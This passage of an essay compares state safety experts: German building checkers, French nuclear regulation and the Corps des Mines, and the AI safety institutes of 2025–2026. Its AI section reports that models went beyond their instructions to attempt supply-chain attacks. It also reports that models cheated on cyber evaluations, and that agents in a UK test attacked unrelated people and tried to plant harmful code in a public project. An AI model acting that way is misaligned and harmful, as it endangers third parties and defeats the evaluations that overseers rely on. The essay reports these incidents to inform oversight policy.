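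Hennecke defends the system as a way to protect the public from dangerous buildings. He says that countries that once treated deregulation as dogma have had serious accidents and now send people to Germany to ask how the checks work. But he gives no figures on how often checkers find errors that could have brought a building down. *Structural Safety and Failure Case Studies in Germany* (2022), a conference chapter that describes the design reviewer as a trustee of the public administration, bases its argument on case studies of failures. These can show how a particular error got through, but they do not include the errors that checkers caught.

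Some German engineers think that weaker checks have already done harm. In *Tragwerk-FMEA*, a federally funded study, Seim, Steffens and colleagues blame shorter planning and approval procedures for many cases of damage that began with design errors. They make this claim only to explain why they started the project, which was about a method for finding errors in computer-aided structural design by working through how each part could fail. Computers were also changing how engineers calculated, so shorter procedures may not be the only cause.

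A count of the corrections that checkers demand, graded by how dangerous each error was, would be better evidence. It would still leave out mistakes that both engineers made, and it would include some that a carpenter would have spotted on site. Comparing checked buildings with exempt ones would also be inconclusive, because the states sensibly exempt the simplest buildings, which are the least likely to collapse.

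## State engineers and nuclear safety in France

France has one nuclear utility, the state-owned Électricité de France (EDF), and for decades the people who designed, ran and inspected its reactors had largely attended the same schools. Engineers of the Corps des Mines, which had inspected steam boilers in the nineteenth century, worked in all three roles. By contrast, a German building authority can send a design to a checking engineer from another firm.

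### From boilers to reactors

The reactors France now uses heat water inside a thick steel vessel, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. That water makes steam in a second circuit, which drives a turbine. Early ministerial orders called reactors "nuclear boilers". In 1973 a decree put the pressurised parts of nuclear plants under the mining administration, which already oversaw other pressure equipment.

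Messulam, a corps engineer who joined the nuclear safety service in 1983 straight after his training, describes French nuclear regulation in *Réguler les risques nucléaires par la souplesse* (2017). He says that France modelled it on the way it had governed boilers since the late nineteenth century. Owners, inspection bodies and the administration debated technical questions, and a central commission then gave the administration a reasoned opinion. A diploma alone did not make anyone an expert, because the existing experts accepted newcomers only after seeing them contribute regularly. Messulam admits that choosing experts in this way invites criticism, and he thinks it acceptable only if a state body with high ethical standards arbitrates and politicians control that body. He also says that ministers and members of parliament took little interest in such specialised questions.

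Other corps engineers ran the nuclear programme. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state atomic energy commission, worked on the French bomb and the first French reactors. Stoffaës, a member of the corps, lists the main figures in *Le rôle du Corps des Mines dans la politique industrielle française* (2011). Pierre Guillaumat headed the CEA before he became minister for the armed forces. André Giraud headed it while France changed from its own gas-graphite reactors to an American design, and was later minister of industry during EDF's building programme. Georges Besse built the uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin, and Anne Lauvergeon merged Cogema and Framatome to form the nuclear group Areva.

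Pierre-Marie Abadie, also a member of the corps, has worked in several of these institutions. According to Annales des Mines' *Biographies des auteurs* (2024), he advised the defence minister from 2002 to 2007 and became director of energy at the ecology ministry in 2008. In that post he represented the government on the boards of EDF and Andra, the radioactive waste agency. He took charge of Andra in October 2014, and ten years later the government chose him to head the nuclear safety authority.

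Corps members never dominated the nuclear industry, however. Messulam remembers many of its pioneers as young military engineers who had worked on the bomb and then turned to civil power. The experts' ties went beyond any one corps. *Supplely regulating nuclear risks* (Mangeon and Pallez, 2018), which draws on about 300 mostly archival documents covering 1960 to 1985, describes a "small world" whose members had attended the same schools and moved between the same few organisations. From 1955, EDF's engineers also learned the CEA's techniques, partly at the CEA's training institute.

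### A safety service inside the industry ministry

At first the CEA judged the safety of its own installations. In January 1960 it set up a commission to examine them. Mangeon calls this commission the common ancestor of the later safety authority, expert institute and standing groups of experts. EDF had entered nuclear power in 1955. Its plant at Chinon was the first for which the commission's experts asked for a safety report, in which the operator sets out the risks and the means of protection. A 1963 decree was the only legal text on nuclear safety until the 1970s.

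EDF and the CEA sometimes reached a deadlock, and in 1968 the industry ministry joined them in an enlarged group of experts. In 1969, part of a reactor core melted at EDF's Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux plant. A ministerial order gave the expert group, called the Permanent Group, official status in 1972.

In 1973 the government created a central safety service, the Service central de sûreté des installations nucléaires (SCSIN), inside the industry ministry. Energethique, a training sheet on nuclear safety, says the service was created because the CEA, the only body with nuclear expertise, could not judge projects in which it was a party. But the new service had few staff and little technical competence, so it still needed the CEA's experts. In 1976 the CEA grouped them in an institute, the Institut de protection et de sûreté nucléaire (IPSN), which remained part of the CEA. The SCSIN's first offices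 were on the CEA's site at Saclay.

The industry ministry was therefore responsible for the regulator, the experts and EDF just as the government was launching a large building programme in response to the 1973 oil shock. In 1974 the United States instead separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

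### The technical dialogue

French experts called their approach to nuclear safety regulation a "technical dialogue", which foreign observers nicknamed "French cooking". EDF wrote a safety report on a planned reactor, and experts at the IPSN examined it. The Permanent Group, which included officials, public experts and people from the industry, then discussed the report and gave an opinion. The safety service used that opinion when it dealt with the application to build or operate the plant. If the experts disagreed, they kept talking until they reached a consensus.

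The safety service issued few written rules. By the mid-1980s it had issued about thirty "fundamental safety rules", while the American regulator had published nearly a hundred guides by the end of the 1970s. The French rules described good practice and were not legally binding on EDF. EDF and the CEA drafted them, and the safety service approved them.

Mangeon and Pallez give several reasons for this light approach. EDF was the only operator of nuclear power stations, whereas American regulators dealt with a dozen operators in 1980 and German regulators with five. The government also wanted reactors quickly. A French plant took about six years to build, compared with ten in the United States, and French experts blamed American delays partly on heavy regulation. Opponents of nuclear power were also challenging building permits in the administrative courts, and Mangeon and Pallez think the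 authorities probably kept technical rules non-binding partly to avoid public hearings on them.

The lack of written rules became awkward when France tried to export reactors. In 1974 the South African utility ESKOM invited bids for two reactors at Koeberg and criticised the French offer for relying on weak national regulations. The French won anyway, after Dutch members of parliament objected to their country's part in the leading American bid and the German consortium offered poorer financing. EDF and Framatome, which built the reactors, then began to write down their design and construction practices in a code that foreign customers could consult.

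### A safety target that EDF rejected

An exchange of letters in 1977 and 1978 shows how participants in the technical dialogue handled a disagreement. Engineers who take a deterministic approach to reactor safety choose a set of serious accidents and require several layers of protection against each. The probabilistic approach is to estimate how likely various chains of failures are and compare the total probability with a limit.

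In July 1977 the industry minister sent EDF a letter that the safety service had prepared. It set a limit on the probability that a reactor would cause unacceptable consequences: no more than one in a million per reactor per year. If 58 reactors, the number EDF had in 2016, each ran for 40 years at that limit, the chance of such an accident would be about

58 × 40 × 0.000001 = 0.0023

or one in 430. At ten times the limit, it would be about one in 43.

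In October EDF replied that the recommendation to use probabilities was not well founded and in any case premature. In March 1978 the minister wrote that the figures were only orders of magnitude. They could still guide a technical study, but EDF no longer had a limit to meet.

EDF had a reasonable argument. Engineers had little experience of how reactor parts failed, and Messulam recalls that data on some subjects, such as the ageing of steel under radiation, did not exist. A calculation based on poor data could have given false confidence. EDF could also tell its regulator plainly that the proposal was bad.

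But the ministry did not publish the letters in the official gazette, so outsiders could not judge whether it had accepted a good argument or given in to a powerful utility. Mangeon and Pallez could not reconstruct the whole negotiation from the archives. American regulators later adopted public safety goals that expressed acceptable risk in numbers of deaths and cancers. French experts preferred to rely on engineers' judgement, which they expected the public to trust.

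### What shared training did for safety

The best argument for the technical dialogue is that the regulator and the operator needed a community of specialists who could challenge one another in detail. Messulam points out that no single person can understand a whole reactor, and that in the early years neither side had comparable plants to learn from. Corps engineers such as Messulam could join these discussions at the start of their careers, and people who had worked together for years could raise a doubt without first consulting a lawyer.

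This argument is hard to test against the safety record. French reactors have had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but neither have American or German reactors, which have operated under many more written rules.

People with the same training can also share the same mistaken assumptions, as the engineers who reviewed each other's work on the Bouzey dam probably did. Outside criticism might have corrected such assumptions, but the French system allowed little of it. Parliament had almost no say in how the nuclear industry was organised until the turn of the century. Independent scientists started a campaign of counter-information in the 1970s, but the official experts reached their decisions in closed meetings. Messulam, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, explains that only technical experts could challenge a technical decision, and the only people who counted as experts were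 already inside the system.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed how poorly French state services shared information. On 1 May, Messulam was testing a reactor vessel at EDF's Cruas plant when the radiation monitors began to sound. The health ministry's national radiation protection service would tell the engineers only that the radiation did not come from any reactor on the site. Its head, Professor Pellerin, refused to share his measurements of radioactivity in the air with the safety service, the industry minister or the public, because he did not want to cause panic. Evidently, not every state service was as candid as those in the technical dialogue, and the public began to lose trust in nuclear experts.

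In economics, regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. France differs from the usual case of a public regulator and outside private firms, because the French operators were themselves partly public and helped make the rules (Mangeon 2018). Lorino (2024) objects on different grounds, arguing that the people most exposed to a major risk can legitimately claim full and honest information about it, and even an active part in managing it.

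### Independence and the shutdowns of 2016

The safety service became a full directorate of the ministry in 1991. André-Claude Lacoste, who headed it from 1993, introduced a public scale for the severity of incidents and published his reprimands and formal notices to operators. He sometimes publicised a problem to put pressure on EDF.

In the 1990s, inspectors and operators found cracks in the lids of several reactor vessels, and later a crack in pipework at the Civaux plant. In 1998 the deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut proposed a safety authority independent of the ministries and an expert institute independent of the CEA. In his report, published by La Documentation française, he also proposed keeping the two bodies separate.

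The government created an independent expert institute, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), in 2002. A law of 13 June 2006 turned the safety directorate into an independent authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), and gave the public wider rights to information. ASN then gradually replaced the old rules with new decisions and guides, according to the history it wrote with Lacoste and other former officials. EDF's chairman welcomed the change in 2007 because he thought the authority's work on international standards would help nuclear power grow.

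The nuclear safety authority used its powers against EDF's interests in 2016. It had been investigating suspected anomalies in reactors and their parts since 2015, and Mangeon and Pallez refer to its notice about irregularities at Areva's Creusot Forge, which made heavy steel components. In the autumn of 2016, EDF had to stop 21 of its 58 reactors for checks. The checks went ahead despite worries about the electricity supply for the coming winter.

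The authority acted partly under a 2005 order on nuclear pressure equipment. The Corps des Mines had built its technical reputation on such equipment. In 1978 the industry ministry had withdrawn a numerical limit after one letter from EDF, but the authority could now issue binding decisions and publish them.

This contrast supports the critics of the old arrangement, because the regulator's legal position had changed between the two episodes while the engineers' schooling had changed little. The political situation had also changed. In the 1970s the government was in a hurry to build reactors, whereas by 2016 EDF was mainly trying to keep its existing plants running longer. Stopping a reactor for checks was expensive but did not threaten a national building programme.

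The evidence on the technical dialogue is weaker, because Mangeon and Pallez do not say who first noticed the anomalies or how long they had existed. An inspector's training helps him judge a calculation but does little to help him detect an inaccurate manufacturing record. To detect one, he has to test the metal or examine the original files at the works. The old boiler inspectors watched the pressure test and stamped the boiler themselves.

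Mangeon and Pallez see the present system as a mixture of old and new methods. The authority still uses safety reports and the Permanent Group, but it also publishes its decisions and the letters it sends after inspections.

### The corps today and pantouflage

The Corps des Mines now recruits about 18 people a year. Around ten come from the École Polytechnique, usually from near the top of their year. A few come from the écoles normales supérieures, Mines Paris and Télécom Paris, and the rest enter through professional examinations. Most recruits train for three years, with long periods of work experience, and then take a post in a regional government service. In *Corps des Mines*, Mines Paris lists digital technology, banking and insurance among the corps's fields, as well as energy and industrial safety. The corps's recruitment leaflet (Mines Paris, 2024) says the corps wants people who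 will transform public policy rather than manage it, and gives EDF's chief economist as an example of a corps career.

Many corps engineers leave the state for a company in mid-career, a move the French call *pantouflage*. By the end of the nineteenth century a majority did so, and about a third spent their whole careers in government. Stoffaës writes that around 1970 corps engineers ran nearly half of France's largest industrial groups. He regards this as a strength because he thinks shared training created trust between companies and the administration.

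Recent figures are less complete. The corps had 882 members in the civil service in 2024, but that count leaves out those who had left. It also includes people from two bodies the corps absorbed, the state's telecommunications engineers in 2009 and its insurance inspectors in 2011. Leaving has probably become less rewarding. In 1985 the corps tightened its conditions for leaving the civil service early, and at about the same time its members increasingly had to compete for top industry jobs once reserved for them.

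Inspectors may avoid offending a future employer. Article 432-13 of the Penal Code therefore bars former officials for three years from working for a company they supervised or whose contracts they handled. Since 2020 an independent ethics authority, the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique, has reviewed moves by the most senior officials.

These rules do less to limit informal ties. The magazine Valeurs actuelles compared the corps's directory to a Who's Who of scientists, company heads and ministers. An inspector who never leaves the civil service can still have a close friend at Areva. The rules are also aimed mainly at officials who leave for companies, whereas Abadie went from the ministry to a public agency that operates nuclear waste sites, and then to the authority that regulates that agency.

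Engineers' moves out of the regulator can also be useful. Messulam left the safety service after four years and later worked for the state railway, SNCF. From 1990 to 2001 he sat on the Permanent Group for reactors as an independent expert who knew the subject and whose employer had no reactors to defend.

### The merger of 2025

On 8 February 2023 the government announced that it would merge the safety authority with most of its expert institute. The plan reversed the separation that Le Déaut had recommended in 1998. In a complaint to cnDAspe, the national commission that protects independent expertise on health and the environment, a senator said the government had prepared the merger without any transparency. Officials said a council on nuclear policy had made the decision at a meeting on 3 February, but the president's office had not mentioned the decision in its statement on the meeting.

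That July, Parliament's science office reported on the idea. According to the headings of its report in the Assemblée nationale's collection, its members proposed a clearer organisation and more resources, but also that the expert reviewers remain independent.

The merger became law on 21 May 2024, and the new body, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), began work on 1 January 2025. It is an independent authority with five commissioners and 11 regional divisions, according to ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025). The law's title presents the reform as a response to the revival of the nuclear industry. Opponents could reasonably ask whether the government again wanted faster approvals, as it had in the 1970s.

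Supporters argued that the merger would improve decisions. Olivier Gupta, the director general, explains in *Une mobilisation sans précédent pour être prêts au 1er janvier 2025* (Gupta (2025)) that the authority now has its own researchers and expert reviewers, so up-to-date research can inform each decision. In 1973 the safety service depended on the CEA for such expertise.

The critics were mainly concerned about the reviewers' independence. Before the merger, the IRSN published its opinion and the ASN published its decision, so anyone could see where the two differed. Now the reviewers and the commissioners belong to the same institution. According to a document on the CGT trade union's website, experts judge more independently when their own organisation does research. That argument does not by itself rule out a merger, since Gupta makes a similar point about research in favour of one.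 The more important question is whether a reviewer can still contradict the commissioners in public.

The French government tried to meet this concern in Article 4 of its draft bill, which required the new authority to write internal rules separating expert review from the commissioners' decisions. Such rules are weaker protection than a separate institute, because the organisation that must follow them also writes them. The national committee on nuclear transparency noted that the government had promised to extend the ASN's duty of transparency to the new authority's expert and research work (HCTISN, 2023). If the authority publishes its reviewers' full opinions before it decides, outsiders will still be able to compare those opinions with the decision.

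Abadie's appointment also gave members of parliament a chance to question the reform. At the Assemblée nationale hearing on his nomination, the rapporteur, Julie Laernoes, spoke of the "dismantling" of the IRSN and said that the next chairman would need greater vigilance, independence and transparency. Another member said that Abadie had devoted his entire career to serving the state, particularly in energy. His experience gives him the knowledge that was always valued in the technical dialogue, but he once represented the government on the board of the utility he now regulates.

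No independent assessment of the merged authority, ASNR, seems to have appeared by mid-2026. That June it issued a joint statement with the national transparency committee (HCTISN) and the association of local information committees (ANCCLI). *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026) praises the lasting importance of the 2006 law and reaffirms the three bodies' commitment to it. The statement is weak evidence of how the merger has worked, because it comes partly from the authority itself. A dispute in which the reviewers want a reactor stopped and the commissioners do not would be a much better test.

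## State-employed AI safety experts in 2025 and 2026

The British government employs specialists at its AI Security Institute to test and study advanced AI systems. They cannot order a company to stop anything, whereas France's nuclear authority can order EDF to stop a reactor. Most of the leading AI systems come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

### Staff, money and access in Britain

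The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and says it was designed "like a startup in the government". Ministers promised another £120 million before the Budget of October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its current funding.

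Most offers for one type of technical post total between £65,000 and £145,000 a year in base salary and technical allowance. The government's usual pay scales for digital specialists do not apply. The institute also pays almost 29 per cent of base salary into a pension.

Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose systems it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In September 2026 the government made Leung the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to its own AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

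The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT credits the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced AI models and securing access agreements with the major developers. Its staff test some models before release and have priority use of the government's supercomputers.

### One evaluation in 2026

On 28 September 2026 the institute published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The institute's staff used simulations to test whether the model would go beyond its instructions and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people trust and use.

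The AI Security Institute found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of this kind more often than previous OpenAI models.

A simulation cannot show how often Astra would behave this way for ordinary customers, who mostly use it for other work. But the comparison with earlier models suggests that Astra is more likely to overstep its instructions, which a company would want to know before letting it work unsupervised.

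The institute's tests depend on the cooperation of companies, which decide whether its staff may see a model before release and how much access they get. For one cyber test that summer, staff ran another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. No British law obliges a company to offer such access, whereas a French mining engineer who asked to test a boiler in 1823 could cite a royal ordinance.

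OpenAI also decided what to do about the Astra result. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how the institute's findings inform its daily contact with companies, strengthen their safeguards and help them make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Many companies have reasons to take the advice, since a damaging incident would be bad for business, but a company that disagreed could release its model anyway.

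Other evaluations that year measured what models could do rather than whether they stayed within their instructions. The AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score does not necessarily prove skill.

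### The institute's own incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Staff were testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, and had given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Some agents used that access against people and organisations unconnected to the test.

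According to institute figures reported by Mint, staff had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Almost all of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

The institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

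The French fivefold pressure test could weaken a boiler, but it rarely endangered anyone outside the workshop. Here the testing put strangers at risk, and the institute investigated its own failure, as the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées did after Bouzey. It was open about what went wrong, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped it improve its security. But it had no legal duty to be so open, and a less candid director might have kept quiet.

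### Advice without the power to refuse

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work invaluable but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so the institute has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

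The AI Security Institute has not asked for such powers in its published plans. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers developers its expertise and hopes that agreed practices will later become formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". French nuclear officials worked in much the same way in the 1970s, when EDF helped to draft safety rules that did not bind it.

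Ministers have also relied on persuasion. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government will also look at how serious incidents and near misses could be reported, and consider changing the law through a cyber security bill.

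The prime minister does listen to the institute. In a letter that Andy Burnham asked it to publish, its directors warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations". Burnham then asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised that the institute would give details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

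The old Conseil général des ponts et chaussées also only gave advice, but its criticism could stop a bridge because the minister it advised had to approve the corps's projects. Advice to a British minister cannot stop an AI model in this way, because AI models do not need ministerial approval.

The committee wants to change this by creating a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the new body could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. France similarly divided nuclear safety between an authority and a separate expert institute until it merged them in 2025.

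The committee has one strong argument. Companies told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they set different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own systems meet them. The obvious objection is that a British regulator would have little control over development in California or China. It could keep a model off the British market, depriving British users of it, but training would continue abroad.

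In 1973 France's nuclear safety service had official powers but too few experts of its own. Britain has the opposite problem with AI, since it employs safety experts who lack official powers. That may be easier to fix, because Parliament can pass a law faster than a ministry can recruit a hundred specialists.

### The American centre and continental Europe

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent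 institute has also run the centre.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In July the British institute released an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it had carried out jointly with the centre. They found the model weaker on cyber tasks than the leading American ones. By August members of Congress were asking why the American reports had stopped. OpenAI, whose models the centre exists to assess, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

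Officials at the US AI testing centre have recently begun reporting informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to transfer three senior staff there. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by AP fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. France's nuclear safety service was also close to political power, as part of the industry ministry, and in 1978 the minister withdrew a safety limit that EDF disliked.

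France launched an AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in 2025 by linking existing public bodies, including the computing research institute Inria, without creating a new one. Inria had already agreed in February 2024 to work with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Germany and Britain issued a joint statement in June 2026 on cooperating to ensure that developers build advanced AI safely.

The European Union has gone further in giving officials legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine developers who break the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises this work. Developers do not, however, need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

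### Comparison with a state corps

The British institute shares some features with a state corps, but not the ones that made a corps a career:

| | French state corps | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive entry | Yes, mainly into a yearly intake | Yes, for individual vacancies |
| Paid common schooling | Yes | No |
| Lifelong career | Yes, though many leave | No |
| Power to refuse approval | Where the law provides for it | No |
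| Review by senior peers | By a permanent council until 2008 | Partly, through advisers and outside researchers |

Polytechnique students compete once, in early adulthood, for a place that leads to a career, whereas applicants to the AI Security Institute compete for one job at a time. For example, the institute advertised for a cyber programme manager with a deadline of 30 August 2026 (AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*). Hiring this way suits a new field because the institute can judge applicants by their past work. It also means that others have trained them, and the institute emphasises its staff's experience in industry, universities and non-profit laboratories.

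The lack of a career path matters most when staff have bad news to report. A Prussian building official could eventually gain an irrevocable appointment. The British institute's staff are civil servants or on other arrangements such as secondment, and they have no corps to find them their next post. Senior staff also change quickly. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and by the following November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were signing *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors. Such turnover is common in public bodies and need not mean political pressure, but the dismissal in Washington shows how little protection a technical official may have if there is pressure.

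The institute's work gets outside review. Its advisory board includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and its researchers publish in scientific journals, including a December 2025 study in *Science* of how AI systems persuade people. The institute has also tested models jointly with its American counterpart, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

A permanent council would review each evaluation before it influenced a decision, whereas journal review may take months. But the council that reviewed the Bouzey dam consisted of engineers trained in the same theory as its designer. Scientists independent of the institute may be more likely to notice a mistake that all its staff make.

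### Proposals to train experts for the state

The closest proposal to a French state school came from the United States in 2021. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, proposed a Digital Service Academy modelled on the military academies. Students would study at public expense and then owe the government five years of civilian work. Congress had not created the academy by the time the commission closed that autumn.

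Britain's autumn 2026 Budget also included an academy, but it would teach people to design processors, which does not prepare them to judge whether an AI system is safe. *Budget Bytes*, by the technology trade association techUK, lists £18–20 million for this Advanced Chip Design Academy among more than £700 million of AI measures.

The British institute funds outside experts through public grants. The Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as people intend, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. A separate scheme for research on wider risks to society offered up to £200,000 per project and made 20 awards in 2025. These grants enlarge the pool of people who understand AI safety, but unlike the pay of a Ponts et Chaussées pupil, they do not commit anybody to working for the state.

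A state school that trained 18 AI evaluators a year, as many as the Corps des Mines recruits, for three years each would have 54 in training at any time. If each cost £60,000 a year in pay and teaching, the school would cost £3.24 million a year, about 5 per cent of the British institute's present funding.

The return would depend mainly on how long graduates stayed in state service. If they stayed ten years on average, the state would eventually employ 180 of them. If they left after two, it would employ 36 and would in effect be training staff for the AI companies at its own expense. Reaching 180 would take thirteen years from the first intake, so a school could not supply the experts that governments need now.

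### Pay, pace, knowledge and independence

The first difficulty for any such school would be pay, since AI companies can offer good engineers far more than a government normally does. Another British unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25. The department blamed recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report.

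The AI Security Institute, under the same department, more than tripled its technical staff in about two years. It pays better than ordinary government jobs, offers early access to the newest models, and can appeal to people who worry about where the technology is heading. Irving, its chief scientist, has publicly urged other technical people to join. Pay therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for a state to hire these experts. A state school would not solve the problem, because companies could hire its graduates as soon as their service obligation ended, as French firms have long hired from the Corps des Mines.

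The speed of AI progress is a more serious objection. The institute has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that this growth has sped up. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow more than 500-fold during a three-year course. Examples students learned in their first year would be badly out of date by the time they started work.

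A school could teach the methods behind the tests, which change more slowly than the tests themselves. The institute showed in 2026 that giving an agent more computing power changes how capable it appears, so an evaluator needs to understand experimental design as well as the latest model. Statistics, computer security and the careful reading of an agent's records will also stay useful longer than any one product. The École Polytechnique was founded on a similar division, teaching general science first and its application later. Modern evaluators would still need regular retraining, which a French engineer's diploma never required.

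Good evidence supports the objection that there is nothing settled to teach. The British institute's directors wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He said that when an agent books a flight, older tests checked only whether the booking was right and could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

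Perronet's school, however, opened decades before Navier taught the theory of structures there. A state school can start before its science is mature, and may help create that science by bringing the right people together. But it may also teach an early method so thoroughly that its engineers overlook its limits, as French engineers found when the Bouzey dam failed. A school for AI evaluators would do well to hire teachers who disagree and to invite outsiders to look for flaws in its tests.

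The people who know most about advanced AI have largely worked for the companies that build it. French state engineers typically moved to industry in mid-career, whereas the British institute has recruited senior staff from industry. These recruits know which questions to ask and what a company could reasonably be expected to provide, but they may also keep friends, habits of thought or contractual duties from their old employers. Former employees told the Commons committee that contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

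A state school would widen the pool of evaluators, since some would never have worked for a developer. But its students would still depend on the companies for advanced models to practise on. The shared training of French nuclear regulators and operators shows that publication rules and legal powers can matter as much as where an official studied or worked.

### Outside auditors instead of officials

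In 2026, American policy has relied on AI companies and auditors from outside government. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading technology firms signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intend, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the commitments also cover internal evaluations and oversight by company boards.

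Outside auditors have advantages over a small government office. Companies can pay them market rates, several firms can compete, and a new president cannot dismiss them. They could also start work without waiting for a state to train anyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have promoted independent evaluation firms.

AP notes, however, that the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises. This arrangement is weaker than French technical inspection, which the law requires for the riskiest buildings, and weaker still than the German system, in which the building authority can choose the checking engineer.

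Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asks what government testing is for if companies run their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One answer is that state testers can check the auditors, as Hesse's authorities supervise checking engineers using the engineers' registers. State testers can also report their findings to ministers and the public without the company's consent, although this depends on access agreements that companies might refuse to renew on those terms. An office with $10 million a year and no permanent director would struggle to do either.

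Amodei has since called for legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he proposed principles in a November essay, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. In the autumn, the White House gave its new Super Intelligence Force 120 days to recommend a federal response. The force's remit includes how AI companies report breaches and hacks.
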